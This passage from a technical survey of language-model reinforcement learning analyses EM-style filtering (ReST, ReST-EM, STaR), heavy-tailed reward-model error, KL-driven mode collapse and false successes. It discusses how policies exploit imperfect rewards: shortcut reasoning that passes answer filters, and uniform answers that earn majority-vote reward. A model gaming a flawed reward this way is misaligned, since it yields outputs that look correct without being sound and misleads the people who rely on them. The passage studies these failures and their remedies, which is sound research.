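EM can also fail when the E-step accepts only responses whose recorded reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues analyse this kind of selection. If the error in the reward is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the kept responses returns to that of the original policy as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and utility has no upper limit, average utility instead grows without limit. ReST, the predecessor of ReST-EM, raised its threshold in successive M-steps, so the result applies directly to it if its reward is unbounded. A bounded reward, such as a success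 probability, rules out this kind of failure, but it does not rule out the slow drift towards D, whose score was only 1.0.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text. A search for inputs with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best input 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35.

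Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed but do not prove it, and two older reward models are a small sample. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow during training, which could leave room for real improvement. Their positive results assume that error and utility are independent, which they doubt is true in practice.

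### When the target itself collapses

A wrong score does more damage once a policy has concentrated on a few responses, because fewer good ones are left to sample. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this concentration often comes from the objective, not from poor optimisation. They name common conditions that lead to it, such as a weak KL penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers.

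A policy can match the exponential target perfectly and still have little variety. If the reference policy produces one correct proof 100 times as often as another and both earn a reward of 1, the target keeps the ratio of 100 to 1 at any penalty weight. If their rewards instead differ by 0.05 and the penalty weight is 0.01, the target multiplies the odds of the proof with the higher reward by 148.

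EM's M-step uses the target-first direction of the KL divergence. This preserves variety when the target is varied but the policy cannot match it, as with the cart and the post, but not when the target itself is concentrated. That limit challenges the view in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which attributes collapse to the policy-first direction and calls the target-first direction the ideal solution, implying that EM should preserve variety.

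*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which the M-step's direction should help. With right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal policy is the original model restricted to valid answers, but a real network may be unable to represent it. In that case, the paper predicts qualitatively that a weak policy-first penalty will drive the policy towards a few valid answers. An M-step fits the policy to the same restricted model in the other direction, which penalises leaving out valid answers.

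Reversing the divergence in the *penalty* is another matter. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a policy that maximises expected reward minus β KL(π_ref ‖ π). The best policy gives each response the probability

β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the gap between the best reward and the others is large relative to β, almost all the probability goes to the best-scoring response. In the drift example with β = 0.2, this policy gives D a probability of 36%, compared with 0.6% under the usual policy-first penalty. The reversed penalty discourages the policy from neglecting common responses, but it barely discourages it from adopting a rare one. PMPO's penalty has the same direction, but PMPO combines it with log-likelihoods instead of expected reward, so D's share can't jump like this within a round.

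The remedies for collapse depend on the scores being right. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, rescales rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all high-reward regions. They report better quality and diversity for language models and models that generate molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the drift example, such a policy would give D 38% of the time. A fixed reference policy has the opposite fault. As *SAGE* (2026) points out, it holds back responses that the original model rarely gave, even when they deserve their reward. If D were an excellent answer, one round of EM would still raise its probability only to 0.23%.

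### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, the usual false success is a correct final answer reached by faulty reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer in 20% of attempts and guesses at random in the rest. With two possible answers, 40% of all attempts are lucky guesses, and they make up two-thirds of the answers that pass the filter. That share falls to half with four possible answers and to 0.4% with 1,000. Choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess is therefore a simple way to reduce these false successes.

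Further rounds of exact EM do not correct the mistake, because sound and faulty reasoning both have a label of 1 and keep their proportions. The proportions can also shift toward faulty reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning sometimes ends in an arithmetic slip and reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while a shortcut always reaches it on the training problems. The shortcut then gains on sound reasoning at the same rate as D gained on C. A policy gradient that uses the same labels also rewards the shortcut.

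Rationalisation, STaR's method of showing the model the answer, weakens the filter further, because the model can then reach that answer whatever reasoning it writes. Singh and colleagues left it out of ReST-EM for this reason, but they did not report how often rationalisation or ordinary sampling produces false successes. They did test their model on the 2023 Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, grading its solutions by hand with the examiners' marking scheme, and it scored higher than every other model in their comparison except GPT-4. This is indirect evidence that training on filtered answers did not make faulty reasoning widespread in the model's solutions, though one exam cannot show how many false successes were in the training data.

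The signal is even weaker when nobody knows the correct answer. Singh and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Huang and colleagues as one round of EM that counts the model's most common answer as correct. If 60% of the model's samples for a question share one wrong answer and the other 40% are right, the filter discards every correct solution, and a model fitted exactly to the remaining samples will always get that question wrong.

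*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) addresses a related fault in GRPO training with majority votes, where a policy can earn reward just by giving the same answer every time. It leaves the answer's tokens out of both the policy gradient and the KL penalty, so the reward can change only the reasoning. The paper proves that forcing agreement through uniform reasoning then incurs a penalty that grows with the length of the reasoning, if doing so changes a fixed share of the reasoning tokens. This discourages empty agreement, but a mistake that most samples share still wins the vote.
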